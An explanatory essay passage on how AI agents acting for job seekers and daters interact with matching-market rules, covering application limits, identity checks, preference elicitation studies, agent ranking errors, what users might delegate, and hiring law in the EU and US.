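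Kanoria and Saban also find that a platform can help by hiding who the best workers are. If employers can see this, some hold out for a top worker, ignore everyone else and may leave without hiring. Hiding it helps even when screening takes almost no effort, so the rule would still be useful if employers had better screening software. But an employer's agent might undo the benefit by looking workers up on other sites.

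A simpler restriction is to show fewer profiles. Some dating apps have shown users only one or ten potential partners a day, according to Columbia Business School. A limit gives everyone less choice but also fewer rivals. Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim show in *Competing by Restricting Choice* (2016) that people with poor alternatives value the reduced competition more, while people with good alternatives prefer a site without limits, so both types of site can survive.

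### One person with many agents

Running many agents on one account is much less of a problem than running many accounts.

| Rule | Ten agents share one account | One person has ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | They submit one ranking | The person may win several places and leave all but one empty |
| Limit per applicant | They share one allowance | The person gets ten allowances |
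| Cap per job | The account counts once | The person can take up ten places under the cap |
| Fee per application | The person pays for each application | The person pays for each application |
| Scarce signals | They share one supply | The person gets ten supplies |
| Only one side may propose | The account must follow the rule | The person could also register on the proposing side |

Every rule here except the fee depends on identity, and the fee does too if every account gets some free applications. Sam Yagan, then head of the dating site OkCupid, raised a related objection to roses in Slate (2012). He thought people could game the quota too easily outside a small, short event like the Korean one.

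Platforms can respond by verifying that each account belongs to a different person. Tinder announced in October 2025 that it would require new users in the United States to take a video selfie, starting in California. The check compares the face with the profile photographs and looks for the same face on other accounts. Job seekers can still get around a platform's limits by using several platforms. The forum post *resume limiting* proposes that governments issue numbered certificates, so that an employer could see how many applications a person had already sent anywhere that month.

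Identity checks show that a real person is behind an account, but not that the person chose to apply or has the degree on their CV. Verifying credentials guards against false degrees. The company in the rose experiment gave every dater a verification score from 0 to 100, based on documents such as a diploma, proof of employment and a household registration form. Both kinds of check require people to hand over private data and can exclude those who lack the right documents.

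### The argument for a "Coasean singularity"

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the effort of using markets helps explain why firms exist. People have to find someone to deal with, agree on terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could make much of this work almost effortless. People could then consider far more options, and markets could use rules that used to take people too much effort, such as deferred acceptance with long preference lists.

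Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A job seeker may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions from it. If both sides committed their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about the job seeker from being asked about leave.

Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion, and they treat whether all this makes people better off overall as an empirical question. They also distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out like shoes at a bowling alley. A platform's agent may work better on that site, but it can steer users towards options that earn the platform more.

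David Rothschild makes a related objection in a comment on their chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*. If platforms keep outside agents from communicating across sites, users stay locked in and the platforms keep most of the gain. But he is more optimistic about agents' mistakes, arguing that critics often compare agents with an ideal decision-maker rather than with the people they would replace. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh raise a more basic problem in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Even when an agent is clearly optimising something, we can't be sure what.

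The argument seems strongest for work that people already find tedious, such as comparing hundreds of listings. It gives less reason to expect clearing houses to spread, because better rankings don't give people a common start date or let them meet each other.

### What users can delegate

| Task | Possible error | What the error costs | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting preferences | The agent overrates pay and underrates the commute | Every later step uses the wrong picture | Yes, if the user checks the picture early |
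| Searching | The agent misses a good employer | An opportunity the user may never hear of | Only if someone notices while the job is open |
| Ranking | The agent puts Y above X | A worse match, perhaps for other people too | Yes, until the deadline |
| Proposing | The agent applies to the wrong employer | The employer's time, and perhaps a scarce signal | Partly, by withdrawing |
| Accepting | The agent takes an offer too soon | Better offers, and the cost of leaving | Often only at a high cost |

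People are not very good at reporting their own preferences. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they liked and then rank 50 tasks. Most people sorted their favourites but left many of the others in the random order in which they had appeared. A language model used the written descriptions to score every task.

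Two days later, 704 of the workers chose between tasks that three simulated procedures would have assigned to them. One used the AI's scores, one used random serial dictatorship on the workers' own rankings, and one let each worker apply for a single task. Workers tended to prefer the results of the first two when many people wanted the same tasks, and the results of the single application when few did. This is encouraging, but the procedure that used the AI's scores also allocated tasks by different rules, so the choices don't isolate the value of the scores. Also, only the workers had preferences about who did which task.

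Longer interviews can give agents a more personal picture of someone. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their own answers, the agent would match 68%. Agents given only demographic details scored about 70% on this measure, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

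A model can also predict its user's choices fairly well without knowing much about them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That would help an agent fill gaps in what its user has said, but job seekers use separate agents partly because they want different things.

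A wide search is less useful when an AI agent represents its user inaccurately. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares meeting a few random people with having a platform search AI copies of everyone. Suppose only one trait matters, people are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the user is at 0 and wants someone similar. The closest of m people the user meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away, or 0.25 for three people. If each AI copy has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25, even a perfect match between copies leaves the real people about 0.28 apart on average, so meeting three people works better than searching an unlimited number of copies.

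Liang proves that two meetings are enough when personality has a large number of traits, but the advantage can be tiny. With 100 traits, the average distance under Liang's formula is 0.990 for a random person and 0.985 for the better of two people. The model also assumes that people judge each other perfectly when they meet, which overstates how much they learn from first dates and job interviews. It doesn't test the most obvious compromise, where the agent draws up a shortlist and the user meets the people on it.

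*Ranking.* A small mistake here can produce a matching that looks stable to the platform but isn't. Suppose applicant A values a job at X at 0.70 and one at Y at 0.68, but A's agent estimates 0.69 and 0.71. Applicant B prefers X, and both employers prefer A. The agents submit their rankings, and the platform runs deferred acceptance with applicants proposing:

1. A's agent ranks Y first, so A proposes to Y.
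2. B proposes to X.
3. Neither employer has another proposal, so the platform matches A with Y and B with X.

Both applicants got the first choice on their submitted lists, so the platform finds no blocking pair. But A and X would both rather be with each other. If A's list had been correct, A would have been matched with X and B with Y.

A loses only 0.02 from the mistake and may never notice, but if X values A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, X loses 0.4. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because A's agent honestly reported what it believed. The agent could have asked A about the close call before submitting the list, but A has little reason to spend time answering.

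Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists with a search from one that completes the transaction, where a mistake can do much more harm. An unwanted application may waste only a few minutes of an employer's time, so a user could let an agent send some within a fixed limit. Signals of interest deserve more care when the user can send only a few. A tenant who signs a lease or a worker who gives notice may find it hard to reverse the decision, so it makes sense for the user to approve these steps before the agent takes them.

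Turning down offers is a harder case, because slow answers hold up everyone else. A user could let the agent reject any offer clearly worse than one the user already has, and have it ask about the rest. That would free up many offers quickly without relying on the agent to decide close calls.

### Platform rules and legal duties

What users can delegate depends partly on what platforms allow. LinkedIn's user agreement of November 2025 forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to access the site or send messages. LinkedIn can therefore sell its own Hiring Assistant to recruiters while prohibiting job seekers from using their own agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that such bans are hard to enforce when an agent runs on the user's own device and browses like a person.

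In hiring, legal duties fall mainly on employers and the companies that supply their software:

- **European Union.** Since May 2018, data protection law has restricted decisions with significant effects on a person that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.
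- **New York City.** Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on software that largely replaces human judgement in hiring. Employers need an independent bias audit from the past year and must tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.
- **California.** Rules in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years.
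- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, employers have had to tell people when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate.

Suppliers may also be liable. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination case against Workday go ahead, on the theory that the company's screening software did part of the employers' hiring for them.

These rules do little for a job seeker whose own agent makes a mistake. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent turned down the right job.
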